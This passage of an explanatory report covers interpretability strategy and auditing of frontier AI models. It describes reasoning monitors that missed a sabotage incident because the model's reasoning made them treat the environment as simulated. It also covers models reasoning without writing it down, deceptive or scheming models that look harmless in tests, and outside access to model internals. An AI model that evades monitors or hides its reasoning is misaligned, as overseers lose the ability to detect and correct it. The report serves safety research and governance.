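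Lindsey gives several reasons. Incidents like the PyPI one have created a need for investigations that the public can follow, and such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less effective, because models can now reason more without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

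Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning. A monitor that reads activations might have been less easily misled, though the weak NLA results suggest that it might also have missed the attack. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably.

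Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the path to making advanced AI go well, with regular measurements of whether the work helps. The team had already made dictionaries a lower priority after disappointing experiments in using them to detect harmful prompts.

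In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but poor at giving complete or precise answers. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can collect evidence for and against each explanation of that action without proving that the model is safe in general.

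The two teams agree on a good deal, for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind mainly argues that a team that measures its progress on realistic tasks will notice sooner when a technique doesn't work. Lindsey puts more weight on how the models have changed. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that monitoring written reasoning was surprisingly helpful, but warned that changes in training could easily spoil it. By the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported models whose reasoning was harder to follow.

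Long tasks are also a problem for both. Most interpretability methods study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one word or word piece, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Google DeepMind suggests rerunning a model many times from just before and just after a sentence in its reasoning, to see whether that sentence changes the outcome. Researchers could then examine the important steps more closely. Rerunning the model this way requires control of its text but no access to its activations.

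Full reverse-engineering may still be possible, but these changes show that two of the best-equipped teams doubt it will be ready soon enough, or think other work will do more good in the meantime.

### Amodei and Nanda on what to expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people should not deploy very powerful AI without understanding how it works. He wrote that interpretability must advance quickly enough to keep up with AI's abilities. Deception is a particular concern, because a deceptive model would try to look harmless in behavioural tests. Amodei wanted the equivalent of a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Recent work on features and circuits had persuaded him that this was attainable, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems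 by 2027.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was more sceptical the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubts that any current line of research, including black-box testing, will give highly reliable evidence that a very capable system is safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave part of a model's activations unexplained, so a failure to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He still sees interpretability as valuable as one of several imperfect safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others.

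The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei wants a tool that detects most problems, and Nanda denies that it will reliably rule out the worst one, a model that hides its aims. A scan could find nine faults in ten and still miss that one. They disagree more about how much to expect from such tools, and the audits of 2026 fit Nanda's account better so far. White-box tools supplied leads, such as the faulty translations, but gave only weak support to conclusions that rested mostly on other methods. However, Amodei's deadline has not passed, and his argument for urgency has become stronger as models write out less of their reasoning.

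### What outside auditors can obtain

Nearly all the white-box evidence in this section comes from the company that made the model. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can examine the model's written reasoning. But people outside the company can't check the NLA results without access to the activations.

The auditor of a medical device may be in a better position, depending on who the auditor is. A company that wants to sell an X-ray classifier in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it often gets by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks companies to say where their training data came from, explain how they kept the test data independent, and report results for different groups of patients.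 Guidance isn't binding, but the agency can ask for missing information before it clears a device, and it can inspect the manufacturer.

A reviewer with that information would probably have stopped the COVID-19 classifiers trained on data like Dataset I, because the description alone would have shown that the data for each label came from a different source. But the FDA generally relies on the company's own tests, and academics see little more than a public summary.

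Outside auditors of frontier models have no comparable standard file to ask for. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments used only public information and public products. Developers usually gave more access only under individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public. These developers could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the auditors published, so readers may not know whether an auditor softened or withheld a bad result.

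Their proposal would give auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff. How much an auditor sees would depend on which of four assurance levels the audit aims for:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more private information and less reliance on the company's word. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
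- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself.

Casper and colleagues made the technical case for deeper access in 2024. With access to the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities it normally doesn't show. Companies often object that this access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises, or send instructions to a system that runs white-box tools without releasing the weights, and that legal agreements could add further protection.

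The European Union's AI Act goes beyond voluntary access. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It doesn't require every frontier model to pass an outside white-box audit before release.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how far voluntary access can go. METR is independently investigating the four cybersecurity incidents. It can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

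Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as when the model changes. A medical-device company can ask the FDA to approve a plan for specified changes in advance. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. An eight-week audit of Mythos 5.1 that began on its release would have finished about two weeks before Mythos 5.2 replaced that model.
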